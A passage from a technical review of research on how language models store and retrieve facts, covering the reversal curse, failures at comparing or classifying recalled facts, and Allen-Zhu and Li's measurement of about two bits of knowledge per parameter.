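Two other studies give evidence that attention then moves the information to the end of the prompt. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studied questions with several correct answers, found that MLPs mattered most in early layers at the subject's tokens, while attention mattered most in middle layers at the end of the prompt. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), preventing the last token from attending to the subject or the relation in layers 10 to 20 sharply reduced recall in English and in other languages.

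These results support the importance of the name, but most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts put the relation first, whereas the biographies put the name first. When the model reaches "Angela Merkel", it has already processed "mother tongue" and might retrieve only that attribute. In the biographies, the position probe found all six attributes before most of the relations had appeared. For prompts that put the name first, earlier studies reviewed by Hochman and colleagues found that retrieval can also happen at the relation and at the end of the prompt.

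In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found a much more compact link between a name and its facts. They searched for individual MLP neurons that responded strongly and consistently at the last token of a name, whatever the prompt asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates for 200 well-known entities were in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the output of the neuron for Barack Obama cut a measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, but left recall about Donald Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had this kind of effect.

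Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for all entities, and activated the neuron for the original entity. On questions the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions included the first token of a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron. The 63.3% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity. The effects were also weaker in the six other models they tested. Some neurons may respond to a word instead of an entity, since Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share one, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

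*How do language models learn facts?* also reports an intervention on models trained on the biographies, using data with shuffled sentences and the full name in each one. The researchers recorded a model's attention patterns at different stages of training, then trained new models from scratch with those patterns in place of their own. The new models learned much faster when the patterns came from a model that had begun to learn individual facts. In the period just before it began to learn them, the recorded model had paid more and more attention to the name when predicting an attribute. This suggests that attending to the name helps a model learn facts in the first place.

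All of this evidence concerns successful recall. Hochman and colleagues used only correct answers, and Yona and colleagues used famous entities, whose facts appear on the web in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li would expect a model to link such facts to the name. Their more distinctive claim is about facts that a model has memorised but can't extract. The closest evidence on those facts comes from a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

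Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read answers from a model's vectors while it processed questions, then applied the classifier to vectors from the biographies of other people. In models trained on questions last, the classifier found many facts in the biography vectors that it could not find in the vectors for questions about the same people. The two vectors for a person's occupation were similar enough for recall in only 20% of cases, compared with 76% after mixed training. They call this causal evidence, but they changed only the classifier's input, not the model's computation. A stricter test would copy the biography vector into the model while it processes the question and check whether the model then answers correctly.

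## Why stored facts fail at comparison, classification and reverse lookup

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests whether a model that can state all six of Anya Forger's attributes can also use them, for example to say whether she was born in an even month or to name her from a description. For the classification and comparison tests, Allen-Zhu and Li started from the 124-million-parameter model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. It could state almost every birth date and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned it on the new questions for some people and tested it on others. Since the model could already retrieve the facts, any large failure had to come from using them.

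### Parts of a fact

A model can fail to give part of a fact even when it can recall the whole. According to Allen-Zhu and Li's slides, a model that gave full birth dates with about 100% accuracy gave the year alone with only about 20% accuracy. The biographies write dates in the American order, so the year always follows the month and day. A month and day don't determine the year, so the model still has to retrieve it from the name, but it has learned to do so only right after a month and day. Shuffling the sentences can't fix this, because the order within each date stays the same.

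Order also matters when a question asks for two facts at once. When the biographies always gave the employer before the employer's city, the model was 98% accurate if it had to state the employer first, but only 5% accurate if it had to state the city first. With shuffled biographies, it was almost perfectly accurate in either order.

### Parity and ranking

To test classification, Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" There are only twelve months, so a dozen well-chosen examples could in principle teach the rule. After fine-tuning on 2,500 people, the model answered correctly for 60.4% of people outside the fine-tuning set, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 75.9% with 10,000 people, 86.4% with 25,000 and 95.3% with 50,000. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a failure, and their slides put the accuracy at chance, but the full results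 show that the model learns the rule very slowly.

To test comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked the model which of two people had the luckier major. With 50,000 people in training, accuracy was 53.9%, barely above chance. A model about 5.5 times larger, trained on many wordings of the biographies of 5 million people, reached 69.7% after fine-tuning on 2.5 million of them, or 73.0% if it had already been trained to state the attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li write that ranking "barely outperforms random" even at this scale, which overstates the failure. The description does fit subtraction, where the model had to give the difference between two scores and was right 1.2% to 3.8% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

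Questions that asked for the luckiness score itself were much easier. With 50,000 people, the smaller model reached 91.7% accuracy when each major had its own answer. It reached only 31.6%, against 20% for guessing, when the question asked for the remainder after dividing the score by 5, so that twenty majors shared each answer. This is odd, because the remainder follows from the score. One possible reason is that a shared answer carries less information about the person's major, so the model memorises each person's answer during fine-tuning instead of learning the rule.

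### Writing the fact down first

Accuracy rose sharply when the model wrote out the relevant fact before answering. For example, when asked whether Anya was born in a later month than someone else, it would write "October; September" and then "No". Allen-Zhu and Li included such hints in half of the fine-tuning examples and controlled whether the model wrote one at test time.

| Question | People in training | Guessing | Answered directly | Fact written first |
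|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 25,000 | 50.0% | 86.4% | 98.6% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Remainder of the major's score | 50,000 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference between two majors' scores | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |
| Whose major is luckier? (larger model) | 2.5 million | 50.5% | 69.7% | 94.4% |
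| Difference between two majors' scores (larger model) | 2.5 million | 1.0% | 1.2% | 78.9% |

Once the model has written "October", attention can read that token, and fine-tuning only has to teach which of the twelve month names go with "yes". To answer without writing the month first, the model has to retrieve the month and convert it in a single pass through its layers, and the training data never shows the intermediate result. Most of the errors that remain with hints come from recalling the wrong month. With 10,000 people in training, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always answered correctly when the month was right and guessed when it was wrong, it would score 95.5% on parity, compared with the 94.2% it scored.

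Training with hints did little for direct answers, raising parity accuracy from 86.4% to 91.1% and leaving the ranking of majors close to chance. Neither training the model to state the attributes beforehand nor adding filler words before the answer made much difference. At least for large models, the difficulty is in retrieving the input from the weights rather than in the arithmetic. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two numbers in its prompt was even without writing down the sum.

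### Naming a person from the facts

Reverse lookup went much worse. Allen-Zhu and Li asked the models for the person who matched a description, ranging from a birth date alone to all six attributes. The models scored near zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Some descriptions fit several people, but that can't explain the scores, because with 100,000 people and 67,200 possible dates, a perfect search by birth date alone would still find the right person about half the time.

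Mixed training had made facts extractable when each person had only one biography, but it did not help with reverse lookup. Neither did larger models or data on more people. After fine-tuning on reverse questions about half of the people, the models still could not answer such questions about the other half. Even repeating the full name in every sentence of the biographies did not help. The name then comes after "Princeton", but the model can copy it from the first sentence and never has to work it out from the city.

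Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first mention of the name to after some of the attributes. Lukas Berglund and colleagues independently found the same asymmetry in September 2023. They reported that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", and named this the reversal curse.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and the models since

Between June and September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 similar questions about 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies, chosen because GPT-3.5 had given their birth dates correctly. GPT-4 stated their birthdays with 99% accuracy. When it had to answer yes or no immediately, it correctly judged whether the birth month was even only 50.7% of the time. It correctly identified which of two people was born earlier in 81.6% of random pairs, but in only 52.3% of pairs where both were born between 1900 and 1910. The narrower test is more informative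 because a rough idea of when each person lived is enough to order most random pairs.

GPT-4 scored 42% when asked to name a person from their birth date, city and occupation, with half credit for a partly correct name. It did far better than the models trained on invented biographies, probably because web text sometimes puts dates and places before names. Novels are rarely quoted in reverse order, and GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. A figure in the 2025 conference version by Allen-Zhu and Li swaps the labels on these two scores, but the full paper and the slides both show the lower score for the preceding sentence.

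Allen-Zhu and Li reported that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 still failed on examples of this kind in October 2024, and later reported the same of Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. Models released in late 2025 do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0%.

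Questions are harder when one fact determines which fact to look up next, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Some of the three-step questions it got right asked only for the day of the month a prizewinner was born, which is the kind of partial retrieval the small model did poorly at. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

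Filler text helped a lot here, unlike in the small model. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers an explanation. It finds that written reasoning helps models recall even single facts, partly because the extra tokens allow more computation whatever they contain, and partly because writing down related facts helps the model recall the answer.

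*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that reverse questions were still harder than direct ones. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know without it. Some of the largest gains were on reverse questions.

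The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared in multiple-choice tests. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the reverse fact is present but hard to reach. But the options include the name, so a model could check each candidate in the forward direction. Success at multiple choice is therefore weak evidence that the weights contain a link from the description to the name.

### Why learning A to B does not teach B to A

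Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the asymmetry arises in two very simple models. One of them reads a single token x and gives each possible next token y the score xᵀΘy, where x and y stand for the tokens' fixed embeddings and Θ is the only matrix that training changes. Suppose x is an author and y a book. One step of training on "x, then y" changes the matrix by

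ΔΘ = η x(y − ȳ)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ȳ is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The score of the book given the author therefore changes by η(x·x)((y − ȳ)·y), which is positive until the model has learned the pair. The score of the author given the book changes by η(y·x)((y − ȳ)·x). Random embeddings with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so y·x is close to zero and the reverse score hardly moves. If each embedding has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, training raises the entry in the author's row and the book's column, and the reverse question depends on a different entry, in the book's row and the author's column.

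The proof shows that training on both directions of every other pair does not teach the model to reverse a pair it has seen in only one direction. If the training loss has fallen to a fraction f of its initial value, the loss on the missing reverse question is, with high probability, still at least f^ε of its own initial value. The exponent ε can be made arbitrarily small if the embeddings have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, after a thousandfold drop in training loss, the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of its initial value. This matches the failure of fine-tuning on reverse questions about other people.

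Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer that reads an entity and a relation and predicts another entity. The probability of the correct answer approaches one for pairs and directions in the training data, but for an unseen direction it never exceeds one divided by the size of the vocabulary. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because this model cannot represent one relation as the inverse of another. Attention from the last position, which holds the relation, covers only earlier positions, so the relation does not affect the prediction. Their experiments used 24-layer transformers without this restriction, and these models still did no better than chance on the unseen direction.

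The theorems leave out part of what makes reverse lookup hard in the biographies. They assume that each entity has a unique partner, whereas about 500 of the 100,000 people share Princeton as a birthplace. Finding Anya means combining several attributes that each fit many people, which might be hard even for a model with perfect links in both directions.

The same analysis covers steps that the model does not write down. If the transformer learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C, training has raised the weights from A to B and from B to C, but not necessarily the weight from A to C. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model then does no better than chance at going directly from A to C, though it can still reach C by writing B first. This matches the effect of hints on the parity questions, but it predicts complete failure where Allen-Zhu and Li saw slow learning.

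### When a one-layer model can deduce from stored facts

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to the parity test. In this task, each city has its own language, so everyone who lives in Paris speaks French. The training data gives every person's city but only some people's languages, and the model has to deduce the rest. A one-layer attention model can do this if it has separate value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, whose product turns the tokens it attends to into scores. If training adjusts that product directly, as a single matrix, the model fits the training data perfectly but cannot deduce any of the missing languages.

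The two versions can represent the same functions, but they learn different ones because many matrices fit the training data and gradient descent favours a different one in each version. With a single matrix, it favours the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, while with two matrices it favours the product with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and it tends to be low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

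In a two-by-two example, Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and training has given her a score of 1 for each. Raul has a score of 1 for Paris and an undetermined score t for French. Minimizing the sum of squares, 3 + t², gives t = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. Minimizing the nuclear norm, √(3 + t² + 2|t − 1|), gives t = 1, the same score as Alice's, so the model predicts that Raul speaks French.

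Suppose the training data includes the language of m_train people per city and omits the language of m_test others. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the full problem, the two-matrix model gives the correct language a margin of at least min(1, √(m_train/m_test)) over every wrong answer. This margin is positive even if the data includes the language of only one person per city. For the single matrix, the margin over the other languages is zero.

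The result does not depend on the connection being real, so a model can also learn false connections. If the people in Paris whose details appear in training happen to code in Java, the model will predict that Raul does too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on real and invented pairings of this kind, with four training examples per pairing. All five learned the real pairing of cities and languages almost perfectly. They learned most of the invented ones to some degree, although in three of twenty cases the correct answer ranked no higher than chance among the five possible answers.

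This theorem implies that a model should learn birth-month parity from a few people, but Allen-Zhu and Li's model needed thousands. One difference is that Huang and colleagues give each fact its own implication, while six months share each parity. Their task is closer to asking for a major's luckiness score, which the small model did learn, though it needed about 500 people per major to reach 91.7% accuracy. The theorem also assumes fixed attention and a single round of training on all the data, whereas the biography model learned the facts first and the questions later.

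Huang and colleagues warn that theorists often merge the two matrices to simplify their proofs, as Zhu and colleagues did. The reversal curse in the one-layer transformer may therefore be a product of the simplification. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows that the curse remains when the matrices are separate. Separate matrices help with Raul because the training data includes a fact that starts from his name. If no training example starts from the book, neither version learns which author to give for it. The paper also proves that a simple addition to the training data can help break the curse in this model, assuming the embedding of the reverse relation is the exact negative of the forward one.

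### Whether the failures are inherent

Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that these weaknesses are inherent to language models and not easily overcome by scaling is too strong for classification and comparison. Their own model reached 95.3% on parity with enough examples, and by late 2025 large models could add two recalled facts without writing either down. Their experiments do show that a small model learns such rules very inefficiently. But before the questions, that model had been trained only on biographies, so it had to learn from the questions themselves which months are even. Web training data includes months and numbers in many other settings.

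*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including GPT-4o, could not combine two of those facts without written reasoning, but could sometimes combine one with a fact learned from ordinary text. Results from wholly invented data may therefore understate how well large models can use facts.

The claim about reverse lookup has better support, from both the experiments and the proofs, but it depends on the training method and the data. A model trained to predict the next token will not learn to produce a name from a description if the training text always puts the name first. The same architecture can learn to do this when the text puts the description first, so the slides' phrase "Impossible, period" is too broad.

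### Reversed text, written reasoning and retrieval

The most direct remedy is to add text that states facts in the other order. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a language model rewrite documents this way, and Allen-Zhu co-wrote a 2024 paper on inserting reversed text into pre-training data by a method that takes less computation. The rewriting has to preserve meaning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two items in a fact does not always give a valid inverse. "Anya studied Communications" supports "Anya is one of the people who studied Communications", but it doesn't make her the only answer to "Who studied Communications?"

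Training a model to fill in blanked-out words can have a similar effect, because the blank sometimes falls on the name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this improves reverse recall only if the training explicitly requires the model to predict the name. That qualifies Allen-Zhu and Li's statement that bidirectional models cannot help. Based on the models' internal vectors, Coda-Forno and colleagues think the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact it can read either way. If so, making a fact available in both directions may use more of the model's capacity.

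Written reasoning works well when the question includes the name, since the model can write down the attribute and continue from there. In a reverse question the name is the answer, so the model has to propose candidates and check each one against what it remembers. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to do this. Its accuracy on reversed facts improved but stayed below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. A model can sometimes answer a reverse question using only forward lookups. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by recalling the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents.

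Models don't necessarily reason about their own knowledge as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by just over one percentage point on two sets of factual questions, and that reinforcement learning also improved recall. Reasoning can also introduce new errors, because a model may write down a false fact and build on it. *Thinking to Recall* reports that favouring reasoning that contains only true factual statements makes the final answers more accurate.

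Retrieval avoids the problem by finding a relevant document and putting it in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found no reversal curse when the facts were in the prompt. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 31% on two-step questions from memory, but it answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the question along with tables of the relevant facts. Answering from the tables requires only string matching, so the result somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval. A real system also has to find the right document from the description, and it has to do this every time someone asks because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights.

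## The measurement of two bits per parameter

The wording and order of a model's training text affect how many facts it can recall, and its size sets a limit. Allen-Zhu and Li measure that limit in Part 3.3 of the series. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to it. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% on a world-knowledge benchmark and one with 7 billion scored 48.9%, but this hardly means that the larger model holds only 1.3 times as many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li instead count the bits of information a model has learned about invented people and divide by its number of parameters. They call the result the capacity ratio, and it is about 2 bits per parameter for well-trained models.

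### From loss to bits

The ordinary training loss averages over every token, but most tokens in a biography carry no information about the person. In "She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology", only the last four words are a fact about Anya. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the loss on the tokens of names and attribute values and ignore the rest. They sum rather than average because the losses on a value's tokens add up to −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole value, however many tokens it is split into.

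The next step converts loss into bits. A birth date has 67,200 equally likely values, so specifying one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. If the model gives the correct date probability p, it has learned 16 − log₂(1/p) bits about it. That is 16 bits if p is 1, 15 if p is one half, and none if the model gives every date the same probability. A model that has learned only the month, and gives equal probability to the 5,600 dates in that month, has learned 3.6 bits.

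A counting argument proves that the weights must really contain these bits. Suppose a model has to learn N facts, each drawn at random from M possible values, so that there are Mᴺ possible data sets. Let |W| be the number of different settings the weights can take. For a fixed choice of the randomness in the model's output, each setting produces one complete list of answers, which is correct for only one data set. The chance that a trained model gets a randomly drawn data set entirely right is therefore at most |W|/Mᴺ. A low loss means that this chance is high, so a low loss requires many possible settings:

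log₂|W| ≥ N log₂(M / exp(loss)),

where the loss is the average per fact. The left side is the number of bits in the weights, for example 8 per parameter if each parameter is an 8-bit number. At zero loss, the right side is N log₂ M, the number of bits it takes to write the facts down.

The main theorem of Part 3.3, Theorem 3.2, extends this argument to data in which the model must also learn who exists and what the possible values are. The theorem covers N names drawn from N₀ candidates, each with K attributes. Every value consists of C pieces, each piece comes from a list of D strings, and each string is a random sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of T. If there are enough people compared with possible strings, then, leaving out lower-order terms,

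log₂|W| ≥ N log₂(N₀ / exp(p₁)) + NK log₂(Dᶜ / exp(p₂)) + KD log₂(Tᴸ / (D exp(p₃))).

Here p₁ is the average loss on a name, p₂ on a whole value and p₃ on the first piece of a value, averaged over random data sets. The first term counts the bits needed to specify which people are in the data, the second those for their attributes, and the third those for the lists of possible values, such as the 300 universities. For a perfect model, the total matches the length of the shortest description of the data, up to lower-order terms.

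The bound needs random data because no such bound can hold for one fixed data set. A programmer could write Anya's biography into the model's code, and the model would recite it without any trainable parameters. The counting argument works only if the model might have had to store any one of a large number of data sets. The method therefore can't measure exactly how many bits a real fact such as Lincoln's birthplace takes up, because nobody knows the distribution it came from.

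The theorem gives only an upper limit on the ratio, which is 8 bits per parameter for 8-bit weights and 16 for 16-bit weights. It does not predict a ratio of 2, so how close training comes to the limit has to be measured by experiment.

### The bits in 100,000 biographies

For bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li drop the third term, so a model gets no credit for learning the list of universities. The capacity ratio of a model with P parameters is then

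R = [N log₂(N₀ / exp(p₁)) + N log₂(S₀ / exp(p₂))] / P,

where S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes and p₂ is now the total loss on all of a person's attributes. The attributes contribute as follows.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
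| Employer's city | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun ("he" or "she") | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The name adds a smaller amount. Even a perfect model cannot predict whose biography is about to start, so the best it can do is give each of the 100,000 people in the data the same probability. Learning which 100,000 of the 160 million possible names are in the data adds log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or 10.6 bits per person. Each name adds less in a larger population, for example 4 bits with 10 million people.

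Each of the 100,000 people therefore takes up about 58.2 bits, and the whole data set about 5.8 million. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 2.9 million parameters to hold it. The small model in Parts 3.1 and 3.2 had 124 million parameters, or 88 million without the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the biographies. Even the lower count is about 30 times what the data set requires, so a lack of space can't explain why the model failed to answer questions about the people it had memorised.

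### Results after 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The wording changed at each exposure, so a model could train on the same person's facts 1,000 times without repeating a biography.

The highest capacity ratio was at least 2 throughout, and no model exceeded 2.3. One lucky run could produce a high peak, so Allen-Zhu and Li also report how reliably models reach their limit. They compare each model's ratio with the maximum possible for its data, which is the total bits in the data divided by the number of parameters. Whenever this maximum was 1.8 or less, the model learned the data almost perfectly. Any model with at least 3.2 million parameters should therefore be large enough for data on 100,000 people. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single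 layer did slightly worse.

These figures depend on how one counts parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embeddings of unused tokens, and bioS uses only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. This is reasonable, since a model can't store anything about Anya in the embedding of a token it never sees. But it greatly changes the count for small models. One with 16 layers and vectors of 256 numbers has about 13 million parameters by this count and about 25 million by the usual one.

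The evidence is also thinner for the largest data sets. For each data set of 2 million people or more, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model, for 1,000 exposures, and chose a model size that would come close to the limit. The run with 10 million people took eight and a half days on 64 A100 graphics processors.

The format of the text had little effect on the ratio. It was slightly lower but still near 2 when each person had only one biography, repeated 1,000 times, and for bioR when a Llama 2 model wrote 40 versions of each biography. The irrelevant details that differed between those versions presumably took up some capacity. But 40 versions did not require a model 40 times as large, so the rewriting that makes facts extractable uses little or no capacity.

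Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the biographies with lists of random identifiers, which let them vary each quantity in the theorem. They varied the number of attributes and the number of pieces per value from 1 to 50, the number of possible strings from 10 to 10,000, and the vocabulary from 20 to 40,000 tokens. The peak ratio was at least 2 in every setting. This is good evidence that the bit is the right unit for these models, because a passport number and a birth city take up space in proportion to their information content, not their length.

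Allen-Zhu and Li use the ratio of 2 bits per parameter to estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion, assuming 100,000 books of 160,000 words each. The conversion from words to bits is the weak step, because their conclusion holds only if the text contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, and they give no measurement of this. The estimate is absent from the abstract of the 2025 conference version but appears on a summary slide for the conference.

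Other researchers have used both the ratio and the method for measuring it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws on the ratio to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same test to models that pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures the smallest width at which a transformer memorises a data set perfectly, rather than bits per parameter, and finds that this width grows with the logarithm of the data set's size.

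### Facts that appear less often

One pass over the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model might see the capital of the United States 1,000 times in one pass over Wikipedia, and a million times in one pass over a large web crawl. Most facts appear much less often.

After 100 exposures to each fact, the peak ratio was about 1 bit per parameter, half the ratio after 1,000 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure capacity for facts seen once or ten times, which they considered less interesting to study on their own. Much of what people would like a model to know about a minor public figure or a small town probably falls in that range, and the ratio of 2 is of little use for estimating how much of it a model can store.

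Models also differ more after 100 exposures than after 1,000, when nearly every design has caught up. So a comparison at 100 exposures mainly measures how fast models learn facts, even when the researchers report it in bits per parameter.

### Lower precision and mixtures of experts

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers and then quantised them, rounding the weights to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) made almost no difference to how much the models stored, even for those at the limit of 2 bits per parameter. Since an 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, these models store about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes them as "only 1/4 away" from the maximum.

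Rounding to 4 bits (int4) reduced the ratio to about 0.7. The 4-bit model took up half the memory of the 8-bit one but held only about a third of the knowledge, so it stored less knowledge per unit of memory. The loss was even larger for some of the random identifiers. These results apply only to one method of rounding after training, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a good 4-bit model may need to account for the rounding during training.

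A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs in each layer, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. It therefore takes less compute to run than an ordinary, or dense, model with the same number of parameters. In Part 3.3, each layer had 32 small experts, and the model used only 8.8% of its parameters on any one token. Its peak ratio was only 1.3 times lower than a dense model's after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times lower after 100. If it could store facts only in the parameters it used for a token, its capacity per parameter would have been about eleven times lower.

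Allen-Zhu and Li take this to mean that storage is not why mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse than dense models of the same total size. Part 4.1 (2025), Allen-Zhu's later paper on the design of language models, casts doubt on this for rarer facts, though it does not affect the 1,000-exposure result. It repeats the test at 100 exposures, again with 32 experts per layer and the same software, and reports that such a model may acquire ten times less knowledge than a dense one. Allen-Zhu does not discuss the conflict with the earlier factor of 1.5. The earlier figure compares the best ratios over many model sizes, and the later one may describe an unfavourable size, but that is a guess.

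### Where architecture matters

When Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models without any MLPs, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Attention matrices can therefore store facts as efficiently per parameter as MLPs, which many studies of factual recall treat as the place where a transformer keeps its facts. A theorem about one-layer transformers confirms that attention can store facts by itself. But MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters in a GPT-2 layer, so a model without them stores correspondingly less unless parameters are added elsewhere.

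After 100 exposures, removing the MLPs cut the ratio by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size had a negligible effect. MLPs therefore seem to help a model learn facts quickly, and small ones help about as much as large ones. These results are consistent with the interventions that located facts about well-known people in early MLPs, because a model may well use its MLPs for recall when it has them, even though training could have stored the same facts in the attention layers.

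The Llama and Mistral architectures also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as many bits per parameter as they did. To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li changed a Llama model into a GPT-2 model one part at a time. For large models, replacing the gated MLP with a standard MLP closed the gap. A standard MLP computes Vσ(Wx), where σ is a simple nonlinear function and V and W are matrices. A gated MLP computes V(σ(W₁x)·(W₂x)), so it multiplies two transformed copies of its input before applying the last matrix.

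Allen-Zhu and Li favoured the gated models in this comparison by giving them the best of three learning rates and the standard models a single rate. They think the gated MLP learns more slowly because it is less stable to train, and some of their smaller gated models failed altogether in one 16-bit format. Very small Llama models also needed GPT-2's tokenizer to catch up, because Llama's tokenizer splits a year such as 1991 into four digits. Changing the nonlinear function or the normalisation of the vectors made no noticeable difference.

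Developers still have reason to keep gated MLPs. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu compared the two kinds on other artificial tasks and found that gated MLPs were noticeably better at arithmetic done without writing down intermediate steps, and slightly better at tracing dependencies in a graph. Switching to standard MLPs would help a model learn rare facts somewhat faster but make it somewhat worse at reasoning with them.

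Part 4.1 proposes another remedy, which Allen-Zhu calls Canon layers. In a standard transformer, only attention can carry information from one token to the next, even when a model just needs to know the previous word. A Canon layer gives each position direct access to its neighbours by adding a learned weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

h′ₜ = h_t + w₀⊙h_t + w₁⊙h_t₋₁ + w₂⊙h_t₋₂ + w₃⊙h_t₋₃,

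where h_t is the vector at position t and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Canon layers add less than 0.5% to the parameters of a small model. At 100 exposures, they raised the capacity ratio of Llama models by 10% to 15%, recovering about half of what the gated MLP had cost. In mixture-of-experts models, they recovered at least half of the loss. GPT-2 models with standard MLPs had no such loss to recover. Allen-Zhu attributes the gains to faster and more stable training.

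Part 4.1 compares transformers with linear models, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory and update it at each step, rather than looking back at every earlier token. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to every design, the three linear models he tested stored about 40% more per parameter than transformers. He finds this intuitive, because a fixed-size memory resembles an associative memory and training can make good use of it, but he reports no experiment on the cause. He also ran the comparison only at 100 exposures. Given what happened to the other differences at 1,000 exposures, linear models may learn facts faster without having a higher maximum capacity.

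Results on real text show the same pattern, but the differences are much smaller. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu tested the 8-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and problem solving. With Canon layers, the three linear designs scored 61.6%, 63.0% and 64.0%, compared with 62.4% for the transformer. The linear models were worse at retrieving facts from the prompt. Across all sizes, when the prompt stated a birth year somewhere in 500 tokens of unrelated text, they retrieved it 72% to 98% of the time, and transformers at least 99.5%. A model can therefore score higher on knowledge benchmarks and still be worse at using facts in the prompt.

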